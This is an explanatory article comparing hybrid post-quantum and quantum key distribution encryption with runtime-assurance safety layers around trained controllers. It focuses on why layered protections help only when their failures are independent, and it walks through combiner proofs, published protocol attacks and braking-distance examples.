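# Layers that fail in different ways: hybrid quantum-safe encryption compared with safety layers around a trained AI controller

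## Hybrid encryption, trained controllers and independent failure

Defence in depth is the use of several protections, or layers, so that harm occurs only if more than one of them fails. For example, Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that a nuclear plant needs reliable normal operation, as well as surveillance systems and emergency plans in case normal operation fails.

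Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers derive one secret key from several sources, so that an attacker who breaks one source still lacks the key. Engineers who put a neural network in charge of a vehicle, an aircraft or an industrial process surround it with simpler, untrained layers, so that one bad command does not cause an accident. In both fields, the extra layers are worth adding only if they fail on different occasions.

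### Agreeing on a key

Most private traffic on the internet begins with two computers agreeing on a secret number, the key, over a line that anyone may be tapping. The classic method, Diffie–Hellman, can be shown with small numbers. Both sides know the prime 23 and the base 5. One side picks a secret exponent, 7, and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The other picks 10 and sends 9. The first side then raises 9 to the 7th power, the second raises 17 to the 10th, and both divide by 23 and get the same remainder, 4, which is the key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 9, but needs one of the exponents to compute the key. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find an exponent on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

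A quantum computer changes this. Shor's algorithm, a procedure for such machines, finds those exponents efficiently, and it also factors large numbers, which breaks the RSA system. Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari (2026), who surveyed designs that combine several quantum-safe key sources, put today's largest processors at between a hundred and a thousand physical qubits, the basic elements of a quantum computer. Breaking a standard 2048-bit RSA key would take about a million, running for days. That gap is wide, but the estimate has fallen a long way: Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, gives a billion qubits for 2012 and 20 million for 2019. Membrey also cites a survey in which experts' averaged odds of such a machine within ten years came to between 28% and 49%. (Membrey is chief research officer of a VPN company that builds post-quantum encryption into its product, and so has an interest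 in the alarm.)

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have a quantum computer. The US National Security Agency said in a press release that adversaries are already collecting such traffic, as quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). Alotaibi and colleagues give a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. If data must stay secret for *x* years and the move to new encryption takes *y* years, a quantum computer that arrives within *x + y* years is a problem today. A hospital that needs ten years of secrecy and five years to migrate should worry about any quantum computer built in the next fifteen years.

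Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) keeps the general scheme but changes the mathematics. In its main standard for keys, ML-KEM, one side publishes a public key, the other uses it to wrap a random secret, and only the holder of the matching private key can unwrap it. An attacker would have to solve a problem about lattices, which amounts to recovering hidden numbers from many linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. Cryptographers believe this is hard even for a quantum computer, but they have no proof. NIST, the US standards body, published ML-KEM in August 2024, and Alotaibi and colleagues put the maturity of the underlying assumptions at years rather than decades.

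Anthropic weakened this belief in November 2026 by sharing a new quantum attack on some problems of the same family. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) found that using the attack against the actual standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Even so, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations.

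Quantum key distribution (QKD) relies on physics for its secrecy, so no amount of computing power helps an eavesdropper. In the oldest protocol, BB84, the sender puts each random bit on a faint pulse of light, ideally a single photon, using one of two polarisation settings chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon in one of the same two settings, also chosen at random. They then compare settings, but not results, over an ordinary channel and keep the bits where the settings matched. An eavesdropper cannot copy a photon, and measuring it in the wrong setting disturbs it. An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement causes errors in about a quarter of the kept bits. The two parties compare a sample of these bits and discard the key if they find too many errors.

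That guarantee has conditions, which Alotaibi and colleagues think papers on hybrid designs often understate:

- The ordinary channel needs authentication, meaning that each side can check who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Otherwise an attacker can sit in the middle and run a separate, flawless exchange with each party. Authentication takes either a secret that the parties already share or a digital signature.
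- The proofs describe idealised devices. Researchers have attacked real ones, for example by blinding the receiver's detectors.
- Typical commercial links span some 100 to 200 kilometres. Longer networks pass keys through relay stations that hold them unencrypted, so security there depends on locks, guards and procedures.

Several national security agencies recommend against relying on QKD in place of PQC.

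Hybrid key exchange runs two or more of these methods and feeds the resulting secrets into a combiner, a function whose output should be secure if at least one input is. Major browsers already combine an elliptic-curve version of Diffie–Hellman with ML-KEM by default, and a design with QKD adds a further source of secrets. GSMA's *Opportunities and Challenges for Hybrid (QKD and PQC) Scenarios* (2024), a paper from the mobile operators' trade association, says that for the combination to provide this benefit, the methods should not be "subject to the same type of vulnerability".

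### Controllers learned from data

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a car, it uses the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead to set the throttle, brakes and steering. In a chemical plant, it uses temperatures and pressures to set the valves. It then repeats the process with new measurements, many times a second in a fast-moving machine.

For most of the field's history, engineers themselves wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands. The rule was usually compact enough for them to work out on paper how the machine would respond across a range of conditions. A trained controller gets its rule from data or trial and error. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the commands score well on recorded examples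 or in a simulator. Networks are attractive because they can handle inputs, such as camera images, for which nobody can write a formula.

Nobody can test a network like that on every input. Six sensors with a thousand distinguishable readings each give 10¹⁸ combinations, and a simulator that tried a million of them every second would need about 32,000 years. For a camera that takes greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Each command also changes what the sensors measure next, so the engineers care about sequences of inputs rather than single inputs.

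Engineers can check a hand-written formula, even though it accepts endless inputs, by reasoning about whole ranges at once. With networks, that reasoning quickly gets hard. Dung and Mai, who write about general-purpose AI systems, attribute the difficulty to the networks' strong non-linearity and to the messy processes they model. Good behaviour at two tested points is weak evidence about a point between them. Some of the properties that matter most also have no formal statement to prove. "Brake for pedestrians", for example, needs a mathematical definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera, and nobody has one.

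Engineers often leave the trained network unproven and put checks outside it. Runtime assurance means watching an untrusted controller while it runs and overriding it before it violates a stated safety property. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes act after half a second and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres before the brakes act and another 40 while stopping, for a total of 50. A monitor continuously computes this stopping distance and compares it with the measured gap to the nearest obstacle. A safety filter changes the network's command by the least amount that keeps the car within safe limits. If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and 0.5 is the most that still leaves room to stop, the filter reduces it to 0.5. When no small correction is enough, a backup controller takes over and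 brakes the car to a halt. All three are attractive because they are far simpler than the network, which gives engineers some hope of analysing them completely.

### Independent failure and shared causes

Two layers fail independently if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Then, and in general only then, the probability that both fail is the product of the separate probabilities:

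P(A fails and B fails) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Dung and Mai show how much the risk depends on whether layers fail independently. A single protection that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Suppose ten weaker layers replace it, each failing with probability 0.1, and harm requires all ten to fail at once. The risk is then 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the layers fail independently. But if they are perfectly correlated, so that they always fail together, nine of them add nothing and the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single protection.

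The two results differ by a factor of a billion, but an engineer cannot tell which case applies by testing the layers one at a time, because each layer alone performs identically in both. The better figure can be badly wrong even if failures are far from perfectly correlated. If one event with a probability of one in a thousand defeats all ten layers together, the true risk is at least ten million times the estimate that assumes independence.

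An event or flaw of that sort is a shared cause, which reliability engineers call a common cause. A radar error is an obvious example in the car. If the radar measures a gap of 80 metres when the true gap is 45, the monitor raises no alarm, the filter passes the command through, and the backup controller never starts. This can happen even if the software in all three is perfect, because they all take their distance from the same radar.

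PQC and QKD can also share a weakness, though it is less obvious because one relies on mathematics and the other on physics. QKD needs authentication, and post-quantum signatures are the natural way to supply it. NIST's ML-DSA signature standard rests on the same family of lattice problems as ML-KEM. Suppose a network derives its keys from ML-KEM and QKD together and authenticates everything with ML-DSA. An attacker with a fast, secret method for solving those lattice problems could recover the ML-KEM secret and also forge the signatures, which would let the attacker sit in the middle of the quantum exchange. One mathematical discovery would defeat both layers, so they are far from independent. According to Alotaibi and colleagues, though, the physical guarantee survives for QKD keys that the parties established before the signatures were broken.

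Shared causes of failure also affect which layer is worth adding. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique that fails in its own ways over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. Their argument holds in a simple case where the first layer fails with probability 0.1. If a second layer fails half as often, but only when the first also fails, the probability of both failing is 0.05. If the second layer instead fails with probability 0.2, but independently of the first, the probability of both failing is 0.02.

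### "Safe if one holds" and "both rarely fail"

Designers of layered systems make two easily confused claims: that the system is safe if at least one layer holds, and that the layers rarely all fail.

For PQC and QKD, "safe if at least one layer holds" means that the system is safe if both hold, if only PQC holds or if only QKD holds, but not necessarily if neither does. This claim doesn't depend on probabilities, so a cryptographer can try to prove it from the design of the combiner, and an engineer can try to do the same for the switch between a trained controller and its backup.

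Combining independent layers, even excellent ones, can increase the risk if any single failure is enough to do harm. Alotaibi and colleagues found several designs called "hybrid" in which PQC supplies no key and only authenticates QKD's ordinary channel. Either a forged signature during the exchange or a flawed detector can then expose the key. If these failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, the risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, nearly double that of either component alone.

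"Both layers rarely fail" is a claim about probability, and no analysis of the combiner can establish it. The link between the two claims is an inequality. If the system is safe whenever at least one layer holds, then

P(harm) ≤ P(A fails and B fails)

A proof about cases establishes the "≤", but the size of the right-hand side depends on who built the layers, what they run on, who maintains them, and who is attacking them.

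Cryptographers have good reasons to stop at the inequality. The probability that someone will find a fast algorithm for lattice problems is hard even to define, and attackers do not strike at random. Alotaibi and colleagues confirm that the field analyses hybrid systems by cases, without measuring the risk that a component fails. The very small numbers in its theorems are easy to mistake for such a measure. In QKD, for instance, the number bounds how far the key can depart from a perfectly secret one, provided the devices behave as modelled. It does not include the chance that a detector does not behave as modelled. The guarantee "secure if either component holds" also does not cover an adversary who defeats both components at once. Alotaibi and colleagues consider such an attack plausible in deployed systems, where the components share infrastructure. They conclude that a protocol proof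 alone does not justify claiming this guarantee for a whole deployed system.

Engineers of physical machines are more used to failure rates, so they are more prone to the opposite mistake of multiplying small probabilities without evidence that the failures are independent. For both groups, the hard question is when the layers fail separately, and how much more often they fail together when they share a sensor, a piece of software, a specification, an operator, or an AI model that wrote or trained more than one of them.

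## What the proofs for combined keys guarantee

Fehr, Huang and Amadori (2023), in *(Quantum-Safe) Cryptographic Combiners and Hybrid Security*, describe combiners as ways to turn several schemes for one task into a single scheme for the same task. A combiner is robust if its output is provably secure whenever at least one of its inputs is. In 2005 Danny Harnik and four co-authors studied robust combiners for oblivious transfer (a protocol in which a sender passes on one of two messages without learning which one arrived) and for other basic tools. In 2018 Giacon, Heuer and Poettering worked out the theory for key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs), which include ML-KEM. In a KEM, one side sends a wrapped secret, called the ciphertext. In 2019 Bindel and colleagues extended the theory to whole key exchanges and to attackers with quantum computers.

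A proof needs an exact definition of "secure", and simple combiners often meet one definition but fail a stricter one. Fehr and colleagues give an example in which a combined signature is a pair, one signature from each of two schemes, and both must be valid. Nobody can sign a new message without breaking both schemes. But signing usually involves some randomness, so an attacker who obtains two signed copies of the same message can pair the first half of one signature with the second half of the other to get a valid signature that the signer never produced.

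The usual definition of a secure key is based on a guessing game. The attacker receives either the real key or a random string of the same length and must tell which it is. The key is secure if no attacker can do noticeably better than random guessing. PQC offers computational security, which means that this holds only for attackers with limited computing power. The main attraction of QKD is information-theoretic security, which holds even for attackers with unlimited computing power.

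### Combining keys by XOR

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the PQC key is 1011 and the QKD key is 0110, the session key is

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

Suppose an attacker has broken the PQC and knows 1011. Each of the 16 possible session keys corresponds to exactly one QKD key: 0000 would need 1011, 0001 would need 1010, and so on. If all 16 QKD keys are equally likely, so are all 16 session keys, and the attacker has learned nothing. For keys of *n* bits, and any known PQC key *a*,

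P(session key = k, given PQC key = a) = P(QKD key = k ⊕ a) = 2⁻ⁿ

If the PQC fails, XOR preserves the information-theoretic secrecy of the QKD key, so a faster computer doesn't help the attacker. If the QKD fails instead, the PQC key still protects the session key, but only computationally, because the attacker has seen the ciphertext that contains the PQC key and could recover the key with enough computing power.

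The surviving key must be uniform, secret and unrelated to the other key. If a faulty device produces only 0110 or 0111, an attacker who knows the other key has just two possible session keys to try. If a faulty random number generator feeds the same string to both sources, the XOR of the two keys is 0000, and the attacker knows the session key without breaking either source.

This argument also covers only attackers who listen. Hövelmanns, Planken and colleagues (2025), in *QKD Oracles for Authenticated Key Exchange*, recount an attack that Bindel and colleagues described on two KEMs joined by XOR. The standard definition for KEMs lets the attacker submit other ciphertexts and see the keys that come out. Say the target ciphertexts contain 1011 and 0110. The attacker wraps 0001 with the first scheme and 1000 with the second, and then mixes the pairs:

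- The attacker's first ciphertext with the target's second gives 0001 ⊕ 0110 = 0111. Cancelling the known 0001 leaves 0110.
- The target's first ciphertext with the attacker's second gives 1011 ⊕ 1000 = 0011. Cancelling the known 1000 leaves 1011.

The attacker now has both secrets and therefore the session key, even though both KEMs are sound. Plain XOR is a robust combiner against eavesdroppers but not against this more active attacker.

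### Key-derivation functions and the Muckle protocols

The usual remedy is to make the final key depend on the ciphertexts as well as on the secrets. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, does this with a key-derivation function (KDF), which uses a hash function to turn secrets into keys that look random. In the designs that add QKD,

K = KDF(K_classical ‖ K_PQC ‖ K_QKD, transcript)

where ‖ means joining strings end to end and the transcript is the record of the public messages. Swapping a ciphertext changes the transcript, and the function then gives a key with no usable relation to the first one.

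The proof requires the KDF to be a dual pseudorandom function. The output of such a function, which takes two inputs, looks random to anyone with limited computing power who knows at most one of them. HKDF, the KDF used in TLS, has this property under standard assumptions about its hash function. Bafouetila and Bkakria (2026) found HKDF in 91% of 44 cryptographic libraries.

Combining keys with a KDF loses information-theoretic secrecy, even if the QKD is perfect. An attacker with unlimited computing power who knew the other secrets could run the function on every possible 256-bit QKD key. If the function behaves like a random one, it never produces about 37% of all 256-bit strings, so the attacker could often tell that a random string was not the real key. No real machine could do this, but the definition of information-theoretic secrecy sets no limit on the attacker's computing power.

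Researchers disagree about whether losing information-theoretic security matters. Hövelmanns and colleagues call it QKD's major selling point, and argue that if the combiner is only computationally secure, a simpler system without QKD may offer the same guarantee. Alotaibi and colleagues point out that the systems they surveyed use the session key in an ordinary cipher such as AES, so the data are only computationally secret whatever the combiner does. Both points are right. The loss weakens the case for buying quantum hardware more than it weakens the encryption, because a KDF relies on a hash function and not on lattices. A QKD key fed into the KDF therefore still protects the data if lattice cryptography is broken, which is the break people fear most.

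Muckle, which Dowling, Hansen and Paterson published in 2020, derives its keys in a chain. Each session produces a classical secret, a PQC secret and a QKD secret, and also uses a secret state *s* left over from the session before. In simplified form, with F a pseudorandom function,

c₁ = F(s, K_classical)
c₂ = F(c₁, K_PQC)
c₃ = F(c₂, K_QKD)

The session keys and the next state come from the end of the chain. An attacker who knows everything except K_PQC can compute c₁ but not c₂, and therefore not c₃. Every link also takes in public context from the session. Because every link is a pseudorandom function, the guarantee is computational at best. In slides on hybrid key exchange, Striecks (2023), who co-wrote Muckle's first successor, lists the loss of information-theoretic security as a trade-off.

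The state passed from session to session helps the two parties recover after a theft, because a thief who misses a later exchange loses track of the state. But it also makes the protocol fragile. Hövelmanns and colleagues note that an attacker who drops a single response message can leave the two sides with different states.

Muckle authenticates the parties with keys they share in advance, and most of its successors change how this authentication works. Muckle+ uses post-quantum signatures, which suit large networks better, and Muckle# replaces the signatures with long-term KEM keys. VMuckle lets each installation choose between shared keys and signatures, and supplies keys to MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic on local links. Muckle++ also alters the key derivation, and its designers claimed information-theoretic security for it. Hövelmanns and colleagues reject that claim because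 the proof treats the altered step as a dual pseudorandom function, which can provide only computational security.

The review by Hövelmanns and colleagues also found errors in the proofs. In Muckle+, the key claimed to be secure was also used to derive the next session's state. The model lets an attacker obtain that state, so the attacker can recompute it from a candidate key, check whether the two match and immediately win the guessing game. VMuckle corrects this. In Muckle, the main theorem limits the attacker's advantage to the sum of a PQC term and a QKD term. If those terms were 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, the sum would be about 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound for the combination would be no better than the bound for its weaker part. The reviewers say the theorem could and should use the smaller term. Neither error invalidates the approach, but both appeared in published proofs.

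### Correlated failures and related keys

None of these proofs assumes that the sources fail independently. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) describes the existing frameworks as worst-case, meaning that their guarantees hold whenever at least one source remains intact, however strongly the compromises are correlated.

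The same theorem therefore holds whether PQC and QKD never fail together or always do. It guarantees a secure key in every case if they never fail together, but if they always do, it guarantees one only when neither has failed, so the second source adds no protection.

The proofs allow the failures to be related in any way, but not the values of the keys. The broken random number generator that produced 0000 shows why. Alotaibi and colleagues assume that the set of broken components does not depend on the values of the keys, and they exclude attackers who can choose one input as a function of another. A newer framework from 2025 by Backendal and colleagues covers some of these attackers.

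The proofs also need a sound combiner, which is harder to build than it looks. Bindel and colleagues designed the XOR-then-MAC combiner to work without computational assumptions. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute for a given message. XOR-then-MAC splits each secret in two, XORs the first halves to make the key, and uses the second halves to compute a tag over the ciphertexts. The MAC must stay secure even if an attacker controls one of the two halves used to compute the tag. Hövelmanns and colleagues argue that all three MACs proposed as information-theoretically secure fail this requirement, because an attacker who changes the half they control can work out how to change the tag to match. Bafouetila and Bkakria found no production library that implemented XOR-then-MAC as of March 2025.

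The remaining condition is authentication. Bruckner, Ramacher and Striecks point out in *Muckle+* that without it, an adversary may immediately obtain confidential information by impersonation. The proofs mostly deal with authentication between the two endpoints. According to the survey by Alotaibi and colleagues, nearly all of them assume that the ordinary channel inside the QKD system and the channels that deliver its keys are authentic.

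The proofs also idealise the QKD key. *AKE Protocol Combining PQC and QKD* (Ferreira, 2026) observes that earlier proofs treat QKD as a black box, much as if the two sides had agreed on a key beforehand, and instead includes the BB84 exchange in the protocol. Real QKD systems allow each key a small departure from perfect secrecy, on the order of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰. According to the survey, these allowances add up over the number of sessions an installed system would run, until Ferreira's bound is no longer meaningful. The proof then no longer rules out an attack, though this doesn't mean that one exists.

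In *Combined Quantum and Post-Quantum Security Performance Under Finite Keys*, Gupta, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) encrypt each message several times, in an order set by secret instructions. They argue that the message stays confidential even if the QKD and PQC keys both leak. In that case, the protection comes from a separate key that the parties shared in advance. Different parts of this key encrypt the instructions, authenticate the QKD channel and supply an AES key, so anyone who steals the whole key weakens several layers at once.

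### Tying the keys to one session

QKD equipment normally runs in the background and stores keys until an application requests one. The local device then returns a key with an identifier. The application sends the identifier to its counterpart on the other side, which uses it to get the same key from its own device. ETSI 014, the most widely used interface for this, does not specify how the applications send the identifier. Since the applications have no access to the quantum exchange, only the identifier links a QKD key to a particular session.

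Hövelmanns and colleagues show what can happen if a protocol XORs the two keys and leaves the identifier unprotected. Suppose Alice and Bob run two sessions, with PQC keys *a* and *b* and QKD keys *x* and *y*. Bob computes the session keys a ⊕ x and b ⊕ y. An attacker on the line swaps the identifiers on their way to Alice, who therefore computes a ⊕ y and b ⊕ x. Every one of *a*, *b*, *x* and *y* appears twice among these four session keys, so

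(a ⊕ x) ⊕ (b ⊕ y) ⊕ (a ⊕ y) ⊕ (b ⊕ x) = 0

Anyone who learns three of the session keys can compute the fourth. Since the 1990s, definitions of secure key exchange have required each session key to stay secret even if others leak, because session keys end up in memory and log files. The combination therefore fails the definition even though the attacker breaks neither PQC nor QKD. Three leaked keys are hard to obtain in practice, but an attacker who has already broken one of the sources needs fewer.

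The remedy is for both sides to check that they saw the same messages, including the identifier. In the protocol that Hövelmanns and colleagues propose, each side splits both keys into two parts. It uses one part of the QKD key to compute a tag over the whole transcript, which contains the identifier, the ciphertexts and the public key for the session, together with the names of the parties. It uses one part of the PQC key to compute a second tag over the same material and the first tag. The session key is the XOR of the remaining parts. If someone has swapped identifiers, the tags do not match and Alice aborts. A hash over the transcript would also reveal the swap, but the QKD key would lose its information-theoretic secrecy if it were run through a hash function. The protocol instead uses MACs with one-time keys, which can be information-theoretically secure.

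The protection that remains depends on which source breaks. If the QKD holds, the session key is information-theoretically secret, even against an active attacker. If only the PQC holds, the guarantee is computational, and its proof treats the hash function as an ideal random function. Forward secrecy, which keeps earlier sessions secret if a long-term private key is later stolen, is also weaker and covers only sessions in which the attacker did not interfere.

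In a later conference abstract on the same work, Hövelmanns and colleagues write that known designs "do not even achieve computational security". This claim is broader than their evidence, since the same abstract reports dependent-key attacks on "several" existing protocols, and their 2025 comparison lists some designs that do include the identifier, though often without a sound proof. Muckle, Muckle+, Muckle# and VMuckle leave it out. This omission doesn't make their proofs wrong, because the underlying model assumes that both parties always receive the right QKD key and therefore excludes this attack.

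In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Clermont and Henrich (2026) instead feed the PQC secret, the QKD key, the identifier and the names of the parties into a single KDF, and use KEMs in place of signatures. They also prove information-theoretic secrecy if the QKD is uncompromised, but Alotaibi and colleagues note in their survey that this result treats the hash function as an ideal random function, which no real hash function is. Clermont and Henrich say no earlier hybrid protocol achieved this guarantee, but Hövelmanns and colleagues had made the same claim for their own protocol nine months earlier.

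The two groups also disagree about XOR. According to the survey, Clermont and Henrich say that the XOR in the protocol of Hövelmanns and colleagues introduces a dependent-key vulnerability, which a KDF that takes in the context would avoid. Hövelmanns and colleagues designed their tags to prevent that kind of attack, and they prove the protocol secure in a model that includes it. Alotaibi and colleagues found nothing in the literature that reconciles the two claims. The criticism clearly applies to XOR without tags, but it is much less clear that it applies to the tagged version, since the swap described above makes Alice abort before she accepts a key. Until someone shows an attack on the tagged version or withdraws the objection, a designer has to choose between XOR, which is disputed but has an information-theoretic proof, and a KDF, whose comparable proof needs an idealised hash function.

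### Falling back to PQC when QKD stops

QKD aborts when it detects too many errors, and a practical system needs a rule for what happens next. One obvious rule is to carry on with the PQC key:

- If QKD succeeds, K = Combine(K_PQC, K_QKD).
- If QKD aborts, K = KDF(K_PQC).

In *Correlated Failures*, Alotaibi and colleagues prove that this rule, when applied silently, makes the combined system no more secure than PQC alone. An attacker can carry out any attack on a PQC-only system against the combined system while also blocking the light in the quantum channel. QKD then aborts every time, every session uses the PQC key alone, and the attack succeeds exactly as often as it would against the PQC-only system. Every security analysis of QKD already assumes that the attacker controls the quantum channel, so blocking it requires no extra ability.

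QKD is supposed to ensure that an attack on secrecy only interrupts service. A silent fallback to the lattice-based key alone defeats this purpose. An attacker can block the QKD channel today, record the traffic, and decrypt it once someone finds a way to break the lattice problems, which is the kind of attack people buy QKD to prevent.

However, the theorem is about the best possible attack, and not every attacker will tamper with the fibre. Someone who only records ordinary traffic gains nothing from the silent fallback, and sessions in which QKD succeeded stay protected by it even if the PQC is broken later. But the operator can no longer claim that the data are safe from an active attacker if the lattice problems turn out to be easy.

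The case for falling back is availability. Fibres get cut by accident, detectors fail, and a hospital that cannot send a scan during an emergency may come to more harm than one that sends it protected by PQC alone. Refusing to fall back also gives anyone who can disturb the quantum channel an easy way to stop the traffic. *On Post-Quantum Cryptography Authentication for Quantum Key Distribution* (Vieira Giestinhas and Spiller, 2025) equates forced aborts with a denial-of-service attack and leaves them out of its security analysis, as work on secrecy commonly does, but an operator has to account for them.

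Stored keys ease the conflict. The survey by Alotaibi and colleagues describes a trial over 46 kilometres of fibre in which QKD produced 7.4 kilobits of key per second and the encryption devices changed keys every 120 seconds. If each change used one 256-bit key, an hour's output would supply one connection for about 144 days, or twelve connections for 12 days. That would cover most repairs without any fallback, though the stored keys would need protection from theft.

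For longer interruptions, Alotaibi and colleagues accept a PQC-only mode if it is limited, logged and visible to users and operators, who can then treat it as a possible sign of attack. Their survey adds that the two sides should negotiate the mode explicitly. This seems the right compromise if the decision to use the mode also takes into account how long the data must stay secret, because an alarm can't protect a file that the system has already sent without the second layer. Medical records that must stay private for decades can usually wait for the repair, but a pump command that matters for only ten seconds should go through.

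### Designs in which PQC only authenticates QKD

Some "hybrid" designs use PQC only to authenticate QKD's ordinary channel. They have no combiner, and their session key is the QKD key itself. A network with 14 user nodes in Jinan, China, ran this way for 36 days.

The design is practical because it avoids the need for every pair of users to share a key before QKD can start. For 100 users, that would take 4,950 keys, and the number grows with the square of the number of users. With signatures, each user needs only one certificate. Vieira Giestinhas and Spiller propose using PQC only for the first round of QKD, since the keys from that round can authenticate the next. The PQC then has to resist forgery only while the first round is running. They contrast this with the Muckle protocols, which use several sources for redundancy.

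The authentication-only design protects session keys less well than a true combiner when the QKD fails. If a flaw in a photon detector lets an attacker copy the QKD key today, ML-KEM still protects the combined key, but in the authentication-only design the attacker has the session key, however strong the signatures are. If the QKD worked as modelled, both designs keep today's session keys secret even if someone solves the lattice problems in 2040.

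## What the proofs for safety layers guarantee

The proofs for combined keys hold against every attacker within stated limits. In proofs for safety layers, the trained controller has much the same role as the attacker. It may output any command at any moment, and the machine must still stay safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers can retrain a network without repeating the proof. The controller can also be a person, as in the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives when the pilot has passed out.

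### The Simplex architecture

Consider a vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its brakes act after 0.2 seconds and then slow it by 6 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres

A well-known design for runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, would let a neural network drive until the gap shrinks to that distance plus a margin, say 2 metres, and would then brake. It consists of the trained controller, a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. In every control period:

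1. The sensors measure the gap and the speed.
2. The trained controller outputs a command.
3. The decision module predicts where that command would take the vehicle.
4. If the backup could still stop the vehicle from there, the command goes to the motor and brakes.
5. If not, the backup takes over and brakes.

At this speed, the switching condition is a gap of 23.75 metres. The decision module has to check whether the backup could handle the next state, not just whether that state is acceptable, because machines have inertia, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. A vehicle 1 metre from the obstacle at full speed has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a collision. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call the set of states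 the backup could handle the "recoverable region".

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, split the safety proof for such a system into three smaller proofs, and used a theorem prover to confirm that the three are enough. Their rule uses a monitored condition M and a handover condition G. In the example, M is "the gap is more than 23.75 metres" and G is "the gap is at least 21.75 metres". An engineer has to prove that:

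- The vehicle starts out safe, with M or G true.
- Whatever the trained controller does, the vehicle stays safe between checks, and G is true whenever M is false.
- If the backup takes over when G is true, the vehicle stays safe for as long as the backup runs.

The middle proof depends on how often the monitor reads the sensor. At 15 metres per second, a 2-metre margin allows at most 0.13 seconds between readings. With readings 0.2 seconds apart, the gap could fall from just over 23.75 metres at one reading to 20.75 at the next, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second. When Slagel and colleagues tried to prove that one drone could safely follow another, they found that the proof required a similar maximum time between samples. The proof also assumed a top speed for the following drone, so it treated the untrusted controller as a black box only within known physical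 limits.

Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the trained controller. If the decision module does so as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested Simplex on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The trained controller regained control only after it had output safe commands for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds.

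Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and a correct switch, and they warn that skipping the verification forfeits every safety guarantee. Even a verified backup can take over when it doesn't need to, because the calculations are conservative and the proven recoverable region is smaller than the real one. The design by Maderbacher and colleagues reduces these unnecessary switches while the machine is running. When a command would take the machine out of the proven region, the backup takes over, and the software tries to prove that the backup could have recovered from the state the command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, that state joins the region. If it fails, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that leads from that state back into the region.

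### Safe sets and barrier functions

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, including that of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The safe set contains only states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules forever. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. A set is control invariant if some permitted way of choosing commands makes it forward invariant.

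A barrier function is a formula, *h*, for how far the machine is from the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, for a smooth *h* whose slope is not zero on the edge, a set is forward invariant exactly when *h* never decreases on the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which applies throughout the set. A function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state *x*, some available command *u* satisfies

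dh/dt (x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all.

For the vehicle, let *d* be the gap, *v* the speed and *a* the commanded acceleration. Leaving out the 0.2-second delay, the distance to spare is h = d − v²/12. Since *d* shrinks at the rate *v*,

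dh/dt = −v − va/6

With α(h) = αh for a constant α, the inequality becomes

a ≤ 6αh/v − 6

At 30 metres and 15 metres per second, *h* is 11.25. If α is 1 per second, the limit on *a* is −1.5. If the network then commands an acceleration of 2, the filter replaces it with −1.5, which is gentle braking. If α is 2, the limit is 3 and the command passes unchanged. When *h* reaches zero, the limit is −6, full braking, for any α. A small α therefore makes the filter intervene early and gently, while Simplex waits until the last safe moment and then brakes hard.

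In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every control period to find the command closest to the network's among all those that satisfy the inequality. Ames and colleagues prove that any controller which satisfies the inequality, and whose commands don't change abruptly from one state to the next, makes the safe set forward invariant. They also show that if noise pushes the machine slightly out of the set, the same inequality steers it back. This recovery needs spare braking power, however. If *h* were −1 in the example with α = 1, the inequality would require braking at 6.4, but the vehicle can brake at only 6.

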